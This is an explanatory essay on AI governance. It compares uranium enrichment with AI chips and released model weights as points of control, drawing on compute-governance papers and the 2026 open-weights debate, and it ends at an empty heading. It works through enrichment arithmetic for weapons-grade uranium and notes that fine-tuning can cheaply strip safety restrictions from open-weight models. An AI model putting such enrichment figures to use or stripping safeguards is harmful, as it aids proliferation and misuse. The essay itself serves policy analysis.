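# Model weights and computing power as points of control over AI, compared with fissile material

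## How fissile material, AI chips and model weights are made and controlled

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries or to terrorists. It works mainly by controlling fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The principles of weapon design have circulated for decades, but the material is scarce, and producing it takes industrial plants that few countries have.

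After ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public in late 2022, politicians and company heads turned to nuclear regulation as a precedent. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes how the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the American nuclear regulator. Nuclear inspectors can weigh fissile material, but it is less clear what AI inspectors would measure. The usual candidates are the specialised chips that supply computing power, or "compute", and the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. How well either would work as a counterpart to fissile material depends on how it is made.

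### From ore to weapon material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of an element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot do so on its own. Mining companies dig out the ore and mill it into an oxide powder called yellowcake. The fact sheet *Uranium enrichment and fuel manufacture*, from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, lists two main steps from yellowcake to reactor fuel: enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, and the making of fuel pellets.

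Most commercial reactors need a uranium-235 share of 3 to 5%, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (2021). The two isotopes have the same chemical properties, so enrichment plants have to separate them using their small difference in mass. A conversion plant first turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which can pass through the machinery as a gas, and centrifuges then spin that gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). The richer gas goes forward to the next centrifuge and the poorer gas goes back to the previous one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that operators link hundreds or thousands of them together.

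In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% as low enriched and uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. Holdren notes that a bomb becomes possible in theory at about 20%, though it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Weapon designers prefer enrichment above 90%, and specialists often give 93% as ideal.

Reactor fuel and bomb fuel are closer together than these percentages suggest. Enrichment creates no uranium-235. It only sorts atoms, so everything that enters the plant must leave it, either as product or as the depleted waste known as tails. Writing that balance once for the total mass and once for the uranium-235 gives

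F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

where F/P is the number of kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, and xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the tails. With natural uranium as feed and tails at 0.3%, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium. A kilogram at 93% takes 232.

The work of separating uranium isotopes is measured in separative work units (SWU). By Holdren's figures, making a kilogram of 5% fuel from natural uranium takes 7.29 SWU, and making a kilogram of 93% uranium takes 202. A country that already has 5% reactor fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it and only 58 more SWU to make a kilogram at 93%, so 71% of the total work went into making the fuel. This share is high because enriching to 5% removes most of the unwanted uranium-238, reducing the original 232 kilograms of uranium to less than 20.

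Enriching uranium to 60% completes 97% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level before the United States struck its enrichment sites in June 2025. Holdren calculates that a further 1,500 separative work units (SWU) could in theory turn this stock into 283 kilograms at 93%, roughly enough for 11 to 14 weapons. Estimates of Iran's capacity before the strikes ranged from 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so on paper the last step would have taken days.

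A plant that enriches uranium for peaceful fuel is also much like one that enriches it for bombs. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply one large power reactor, and Holdren estimates that the same number could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year. The electricity to enrich enough for a simple bomb would cost at most $150,000 at American industrial prices. The obstacle for a would-be nuclear state is getting the plant and the skill to run it, so controls on the material extend to the machines that make it.

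Plutonium, the other route to a bomb, forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

### Why control settled on the material

A government could try to guard the knowledge of how to build a bomb, the material it is made from, or both. The classic evidence on how far the knowledge can be guarded comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project of the 1960s. France had become the fourth country to test a bomb in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about an unknown "Nth" country that might be next. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapon-design centre, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

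The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified government records, reports that the physicists had to avoid classified information but could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions could not give them hints. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, over the simpler uranium gun design, in part because they found it the more interesting problem. They finished the design in December 1966 and staged a hypothetical test the next April. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

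Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warns against relying too heavily on the experiment. Government reviewers blacked out the passages that would show whether the bomb would have worked. According to the surviving parts of the official critique, the laboratory's own calculations differed from the young physicists' numbers, and the critics thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein, who studies the history of nuclear secrecy, has a hunch that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, "if anything". He adds that a design on paper is a long way from a finished device. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it. He told officials that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and he thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints.

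The public record shows only that three able beginners, working from open literature, produced a design that they and the laboratory's briefers regarded as a success. Nobody outside the classified world can check it. The experiment's cost estimates may be the more useful result, since they hold whether or not the design was sound. The design took three person-years. The estimate for making 50 kilograms of plutonium assumed a 200-megawatt reactor with uranium and plutonium processing plants, at a typical cost of $60 million in the money of the time. Running the complex would take several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. A country can revise a failed design, but it can't make the plutonium for a bomb without the reactor.

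The policy predates the experiment, since the IAEA was founded in 1957. Governments have also never relied on the scarcity of material alone. In the United States, weapon-design information is secret from the moment someone produces it, under a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". In *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), the legal scholar Karl Muth argues that states should control fissile material strictly but publish tested designs for basic weapons, which he describes as a minority view. The mainstream position is that states should keep designs secret where they can and treat the material as the main barrier.

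That barrier depends on treaty rules and on inspectors who check compliance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article 3 requires each of them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Through these safeguards, the IAEA seeks to verify independently that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses or misuses nuclear facilities. It keeps accounts of the material and sends inspectors to check that the accounts match the material present.

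The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of talks that followed India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 member governments, which agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law. Besides uranium and plutonium, the group's "trigger list" includes reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and related technology and software. A country that imports anything on the list must accept safeguards. In 1992 the group added controls on industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, after a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had used such goods in a secret weapons programme.

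This system is under strain. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet, had put forward four versions of an outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling a third failure to reach consensus "disastrous for this regime". In November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The nuclear system still depends on states choosing to stay in it, which matters to any proposal to use it as a model for AI.

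### From chip design to a running model

Current AI models are artificial neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power (compute) as the three technical inputs to making a model, all of which depend on skilled people. Data and algorithms are information and easy to share, while compute comes from hardware.

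The production of AI chips depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer of AI chips but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC, to manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. It depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of those machines. Each of the three companies occupies a chokepoint, a step performed by so few companies that controlling it controls the steps that follow. Since 2022, the United States has used these chokepoints to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

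Operators then install the chips in data centres. Sastry and colleagues write that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in one high-performance cluster, and a correspondingly large power supply. To train a model, a developer first chooses its architecture, such as the number of layers in the network, and the data. The chips then run the data through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, much as enrichment engineers count separative work.

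Training produces a set of computer files that contain the model's weights. Running the model, which is called inference, requires the weights, the architecture and chips, though a single copy needs far fewer chips than training did. Developers usually improve a model further before they put it to use, often by fine-tuning, which means training it on a smaller and more specific set of data at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

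Weapon material is used up or can be in only one place at a time, and a second kilogram costs about as much as the first. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and the original owner still has the first copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore group trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are inherently difficult to control.

Whether copies spread depends at first on the developer. With closed access, the provider keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, watch for misuse and close an account. With released weights, also called open weights, anyone may download the files and run them on their own hardware, where the provider can do none of these things. Developers can release weights without the training data or training code, so a model with open weights is not always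 "open source" in the fuller sense programmers use. Klyman and Piliero write that little can prevent a model's spread after an open release, and that fine-tuning can easily and cheaply remove its safety restrictions.

Fissile material has more than one possible counterpart in AI production. Chips are physical and scarce, like uranium-235, but their role is closer to that of centrifuges, because they process something else without being used up. Klyman and Piliero make roughly this comparison, treating AI chips, like enrichment and reprocessing, as the physical step that nobody can skip. Weights are the end product, like highly enriched uranium, and hold the result of all the costly work, but they can be copied.

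One view, developed by Sastry and colleagues, is that chips are the thing to control, because they are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. Another is that released weights are more like fissile material, specifically material that has already been enriched, because anyone who downloads them gets the most expensive part of the work for free. A third is that AI has no equivalent of fissile material, and that governments should focus mainly on norms for how states and companies behave, as Klyman and Piliero recommend.

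## The case that chips are AI's fissile material

People who want to govern AI through its chips argue, much as nuclear policymakers did, that a government can still control a scarce physical input after knowledge has spread. Sastry and colleagues make this argument most fully, starting with the importance of computing power. The computing power used to train notable AI systems grew about 350 million-fold over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Chips' performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips, which they did because larger training runs reliably produced better models.

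Sastry and colleagues also argue that regulators cannot wait until a model is in use. One copy of a trained model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, too few for regulators to find reliably, but regulators can monitor the large clusters that train leading models.

### Four properties that make computing power governable

Large AI installations are hard to hide, a property that Sastry and colleagues call detectability. A leading AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American households. Its building may cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need a long series of permits. A data centre may be easier to find than its nuclear counterpart, an enrichment plant or reactor. Holdren estimated that the electricity needed to enrich enough uranium for a simple bomb costs at most $150,000. At American industrial prices,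 a 25-megawatt AI cluster would use $150,000 worth of electricity in about three days. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its chips are doing.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. The holder can disconnect a user, and computing time taken by one user is unavailable to anyone else. A kilogram of uranium is excludable in the same way. Published algorithms are more like bomb designs, because nobody can withdraw them from circulation. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

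Computing power is also easy to measure. Inspectors can count chips and rate them by operations per second, memory and how fast they exchange data, much as nuclear inspectors use kilograms, enrichment levels and separative work units. These measurements let lawmakers set thresholds. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

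The last property is concentrated supply. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and TSMC and ASML held the similar positions described above. The nuclear trade is more dispersed, with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use industrial good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Chip controls can therefore work with the agreement of far fewer companies and governments. The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets makers of finished goods against companies at single steps in a production chain. A monopoly can also end, and Sastry and colleagues accept that cutting China off from chips gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement.

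They rate the ingredients of AI and the resulting trained model on all four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
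| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

### Chips as centrifuges

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the two production lines. The nuclear line runs from ore through yellowcake to low or highly enriched uranium, and the AI line runs from raw materials through chips to a model below or above some level of capability. Both lines are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses.

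Read this way, the chip takes the place of yellowcake, but Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote to the same appendix that this is wrong. Yellowcake is the material being processed, whereas chips process data. They therefore offer a better match, in which a single chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The correction weakens their case less than it might seem to, because nuclear controls also cover centrifuges. Enrichment capacity determines a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and Sastry and colleagues call it a key focus of nonproliferation. A similar calculation works for chips. Sastry and colleagues mention a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and for a cost estimate they assume that an H100 sustains 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. On those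 figures, the cluster could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 39 days and reach 10^26 operations in about 195 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, and for how long, can calculate the most training that could have been done there.

However, AI has no counterpart to an enrichment plant's material balance. A shortfall in the plant's uranium accounts may point to theft or diversion, but a developer can copy data before training and the weights afterwards, so the amounts need not balance. Chip controls can borrow the nuclear rules for equipment, but accounting for what the chips produce requires a different approach.

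### The proposal to treat chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

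They want to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain rival great powers, they rely mainly on deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage the others' AI projects. They also expect China to see that guarding its own chips is in its interest. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapon materials in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

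Under the proposal, a seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good track record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. More enforcement officers would visit sites to check the chips' locations against the records. Tamper-evident cameras, which the IAEA already uses in nuclear plants, would monitor the chips between visits, and satellite images would help to find undeclared data centres. Officials would also verify that old chips had been scrapped, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then resell it.

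Hendrycks and colleagues add that engineers can build security controls into chips, which they cannot do with uranium. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, which is accurate enough to identify the country. It could require a new cryptographic licence at intervals and stop working without one. It could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make a secret cluster harder to assemble. They argue that much of this needs only new firmware, the software closest to the hardware. They do not expect perfect security, and they present these features as a supplement to export controls.

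Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", modelled partly on nuclear nonproliferation, that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed threshold. It would combine limits built into hardware, a global registry of chips, and quotas on chip production. They acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready.

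"Chips for Peace", a 2024 framework by Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. As Hatz (2025) describes it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, member states would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and jointly withholding key inputs from non-members. Hatz also notes the objection that a club of advanced states may deepen global inequality, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime.

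### What the 95% correlation shows

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips matter enough to justify such controls. They cite two sources for a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They conclude that export controls on chips substantially limit what rogue actors can do.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, tested 27 base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions). It combined their results on 12 benchmarks into one capabilities score, which captured 78.3% of the variation in the results. Ranking the models by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by training compute, with a Spearman correlation of 96.5%. This measure compares only rankings, so it shows that models with more compute nearly always scored higher, but not by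 how much. The models all had released weights and dated from 2024 or earlier.

The other source is Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They studied 77 base models from 21 families, a family being a set of related models of different sizes, such as Meta's three Llama 2 models. They describe the relation between capability and compute as

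S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

where S is a model's capability score, C is its training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for the family f. The fit within families was close, with an R² above 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 or more. But the constants differ between families, because some developers turn compute into capability much more efficiently than others. The variation was too wide for Ruan and colleagues to fit one ordinary compute curve to all the models. They built their predictions on benchmark-derived capability scores instead, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these predict performance better than compute or model size does.

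Under the formula, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brings the same gain. Halving a developer's compute lowers its capability by only about 30% as much as a tenfold cut would. Leaky controls that only raise the price of chips may therefore have little effect, while controls that leave a group with a hundredth of others' compute or less could matter a great deal. Better training methods change the formula's constants, so a limit on chips caps capability only while methods stay the same.

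*Safetywashing* contains evidence that may support the holders' case better than their headline figure does. Ren and colleagues also tested tuned chat models on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The correlation between training compute and this hazardous knowledge was 91% for biology, 83% for chemistry and 86% for cybersecurity. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than building a working weapon, but the results suggest that dangerous knowledge rises with compute along with other capabilities. Sastry and colleagues add that specialised models, such as those trained on biological data, could be dangerous with far less compute.

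Together, the two studies support the claim that a group with few chips will struggle to train a leading general-purpose model. But as Sastry and colleagues warn, the group may still be able to download the weights of one that somebody else has released.

### Where the comparison strains

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and found that critics often reject the comparison because the technologies are so different. Hatz replies that an analogy can supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas without a close likeness. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to a proposal to treat chips like uranium, because Hatz also says that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. The differences therefore have to be weighed one by one.

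Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect at ports and borders than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and that many nuclear inspections depend on matching radiation to the properties of uranium and plutonium. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards, using unique identifiers and inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues would add chips that report their own location. Both measures work best for chips made after the rules begin, and neither gives customs officers an equivalent of a radiation detector. The stronger reply is that a few smuggled chips are not enough for a training cluster, and a large cluster can be detected by its power use.

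Another difficulty is that manufacturers sell chips by the million for ordinary purposes. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer devices and regulate only industrial-scale AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. That estimate predates the surge in Nvidia's sales, and exempting consumer devices solves only part of the problem. Most of the work done on data-centre chips is running models for customers, and the same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 93% can treat it as a warning because it has so few civilian uses, but one who finds AI chips has to ask what they are for. Sastry and colleagues propose that cloud companies should identify their large customers and report very large training runs. They admit that a determined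 group might one day link many gaming chips together, with some loss of performance.

Training also doesn't use chips up, so a diverted chip can train one model after another. This objection loses most of its force when chips are compared with centrifuges, which also keep working and which nuclear suppliers still control. A chip that needed a regularly renewed licence to run would be easier to control than a stolen centrifuge, because the authorities could stop it by letting the licence lapse.

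The difference in ageing is harder to answer. Highly enriched uranium from the 1960s is still weapon material today, while a chip falls behind within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage, because owners keep replacing their chips and each new generation can have better security. But better chips also make any fixed level of capability cheaper to reach. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, the hardware cost of a given training run will fall to between 1/16 and 1/32 of its starting level in ten years, before counting any improvement in methods. The separative work needed to produce a kilogram of 93% enriched uranium, given the same feed and tails, does not fall over time.

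Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This keeps the rule up to date but extends it to ever smaller and more numerous clusters. Sastry and colleagues accept that hardware and software progress will weaken many of the controls. They suggest that governing compute may determine when a capability spreads, and to whom first, more than whether it spreads at all. On that view, governments should use the delay to prepare defences while only a few actors still have the most powerful computing.

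## The case that released weights are material already enriched

Chip controls rest on the assumption that anyone who wants a powerful model has to train it. That assumption is false for anyone who can download published weights. Sastry and colleagues concede this in their appendix on uranium, where they find "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". They reason that the nuclear regime survives leaks of scientific information about bombs because the recipient still lacks the material. But a person with moderate skill in machine learning who obtains published weights can bypass the large amount of computing that training requires. They want governments to have rules in place before highly capable weights are widely available.

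Their own diagram of the two production lines still suggests a parallel, because it puts the trained model in the place of enriched uranium. On that reading, publishing weights is like an enrichment plant leaving its product at the gate for anyone to collect. No government has ever done this with uranium, but the argument from the comparison can still be set out and tested.

### The argument in steps

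1. Training is the most expensive stage of making a model, and the easiest for outsiders to see.
2. The weights are the product of that stage.
3. Whoever receives the weights can use or adapt the model without repeating the training.
4. Nobody can take published weights back.

If all four claims hold, controls on training limit who can make a model, but not who can have one after somebody publishes it.

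Chip controls already rely on training being costly and visible, and weights are, almost by definition, what training produces. The claim that publication is irreversible also has wide support. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that anyone can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise assumes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The remaining claim, that a recipient can skip the costly stage, needs more care because it depends on how much work is left after the release. For uranium, engineers can calculate the remaining work exactly.

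### How much of the work is already in reactor fuel

Separative work is the value of what leaves an enrichment plant minus the value of what enters it. "Value" here has nothing to do with price. It measures how well sorted the two isotopes are:

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and xp, xt and xf are the fraction of each that is uranium-235. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope.

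Take natural uranium at 0.711% uranium-235, a more exact figure than the usual 0.7%, and tails at 0.3%. By the mass balance, one kilogram at 90% needs 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

SWU = 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193

A kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5% has a value of 2.780, needs 10.22 kilograms of feed and leaves 9.22 kilograms of tails:

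SWU = 2.780 + (9.22 × 5.771) − (10.22 × 4.869) ≈ 6.23

It takes more than 20 kilograms of this fuel to make one kilogram at 90%. The exact amount depends on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves behind in the second step. The operator can stop when the leftover uranium is back at the natural level and return it to the plant as feed, or strip it down to 0.3%.

| Leftover uranium in the second step | 4.5% fuel needed | Work already done | Work still to do | Share already done |
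|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711%, reused as feed | 23.6 kg | 147 SWU | 46 SWU | 76% |
| 0.3%, discarded | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 60 SWU | 69% |

A group that stole the fuel would therefore need to do only a quarter to a third as much enrichment as a group starting with natural uranium.

### The matching claim about training

For AI, the matching share is the computing used for training as a fraction of the total used for training and for a recipient's later modifications. If modification took 1% as much computing as training, 99% of the total would already have been done when the weights were released. The share would fall to uranium's 76% only if a recipient used nearly a third as much computing as the original developer did.

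Özcan and colleagues describe training as very resource-intensive and fine-tuning published weights as requiring minimal cost and effort. They give no ratio, but their description implies that training accounts for well over three quarters of the total work. Iran's 60% uranium, with 97% of the enrichment work done, may therefore be a closer match than reactor fuel. A released model can also be used as it is, whereas 4.5% uranium can't explode without further enrichment.

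The high share applies to a recipient who wants an ability that the model already has, perhaps behind safeguards that fine-tuning can remove, but not to one who wants a better model than the one released. Enrichment has an end point, since uranium can't be purer than 100%, but a developer can always train a stronger model, and that takes a new and usually larger training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from the summer of 2026, makes this point by contrasting today's AI with what some of OpenAI's critics feared in 2016. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. Today, the essay argues, people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it. That is slightly too strong, because a recipient can often improve a model at a particular task, but the release doesn't include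 the means to train a stronger model, which would be the equivalent of the enrichment plant.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

A person can accept all of this and still oppose a ban on released weights. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model with released weights, came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict them. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own position on 27 July.

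Amodei wrote that released weights may be riskier than closed models because developers struggle to build lasting safeguards into them or to see how people use them, and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He did not compare released weights with uranium. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would achieve little, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

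Amodei proposed three other measures. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. In the uranium comparison, he would restrict the means of enrichment and inspect the product before it leaves the plant. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

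Misuse of released weights is also his secondary concern. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. The most dangerous model, he wrote, may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. The enriched-material argument has little bearing on that danger, because a state that can train its own frontier models doesn't need anyone to publish weights. The argument applies mainly to smaller states, criminal groups and individuals.

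Astral Codex Ten calls the statement ambiguous. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the essay says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a mandatory test failed every such model, it would work much like a ban on the most capable releases. Amodei answers that testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research on training methods that might make them safer. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker open competition, though Amodei denies that this is his aim.

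### Where the comparison understates or overstates the danger

Everyone who downloads a model gets all of it, while a stolen stock of uranium has to be divided among its buyers. Running the model, even a million times, leaves the files unchanged. Developers may also have an incentive to publish weights, because doing so can bring them users and influence, whereas a government that gave away enriched uranium would lose something expensive.

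Once the copies are out, the developer can rely only on its licence terms. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited military use. They also cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Uranium doesn't become more dangerous when someone adapts it for a harmless purpose. In all these respects, releasing a model is worse than losing a stock of uranium.

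Other differences make released weights less dangerous than enriched uranium. Weights do nothing without chips to run them, and a large model needs more than a home computer. Enriched uranium also needs other parts before it becomes a weapon, but chips have so many ordinary uses that the need for them is less of a safeguard than it may seem. Released weights also lose much of their advantage as better models appear, while highly enriched uranium does not become obsolete in this way.

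Models also differ from one another far more than batches of weapon-grade uranium do. Among the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but treating that whole range as equivalent to highly enriched uranium would make no sense. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers release the more capable models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The IAEA can draw its line at 20% because enrichment is a single number with a known relation to bomb-making, and nobody has an equally good number for models.

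Weights also have no critical mass. A tenth of the uranium needed for a bomb can't produce a nuclear explosion of any size, but a weaker model may still give an attacker some help. Harm from released models may therefore grow gradually, and an Astral Codex Ten essay uses this to argue for waiting. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so governments will see small attacks first and respond with a ban, and campaigning for one now would waste political effort.

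The weak point in this case is that published weights can't be recalled. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier copy in use, including the one that helped the attacker. The essay concedes that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come before a large one.

### Are weights more like a bomb design?

Weights are files, and nuclear policy treats information as a lesser barrier than material. This suggests a rival comparison, in which publishing weights is like leaking a bomb design and does similarly little damage. Sastry and colleagues cite the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp and the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley to show that design information is often not enough for proliferation. The cited work supports this, but it also complicates the idea that scarce material is the obstacle.

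In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic uranium centrifuge without foreign help or goods that suppliers control. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as saying that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. He adds that the plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

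Kemp bases these conclusions on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research and development programme is still hard, and this seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and Kemp thinks governments should concentrate on the fears and ambitions that make states want one.

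If Kemp is right, controlling enrichment technology protects the world less than its supporters believe, at least against determined states. That weakens any argument about chips or weights that relies on the nuclear regime's success. It also makes the saving from a frontier release look larger by comparison, because the recipient avoids training that can require a data centre costing billions of dollars, whereas a state that acquired enriched uranium might avoid building only a $20 million plant.

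Technical information speeds up a nuclear programme. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* says that a 1960 report by the centrifuge engineer Gernot Zippe helped Iraqi scientists with their centrifuges. In 1964 the American contractor Union Carbide estimated that one class of countries would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant, or five if they had some technical knowledge of American work, according to the National Security Archive. Five years still remained because the recipient had to turn what it had read into working machines. Someone who downloads weights has no such building period, because chips carry out the calculations directly and the recipient doesn't have to understand how the developer arrived at the weights.

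### How much skill weights can replace

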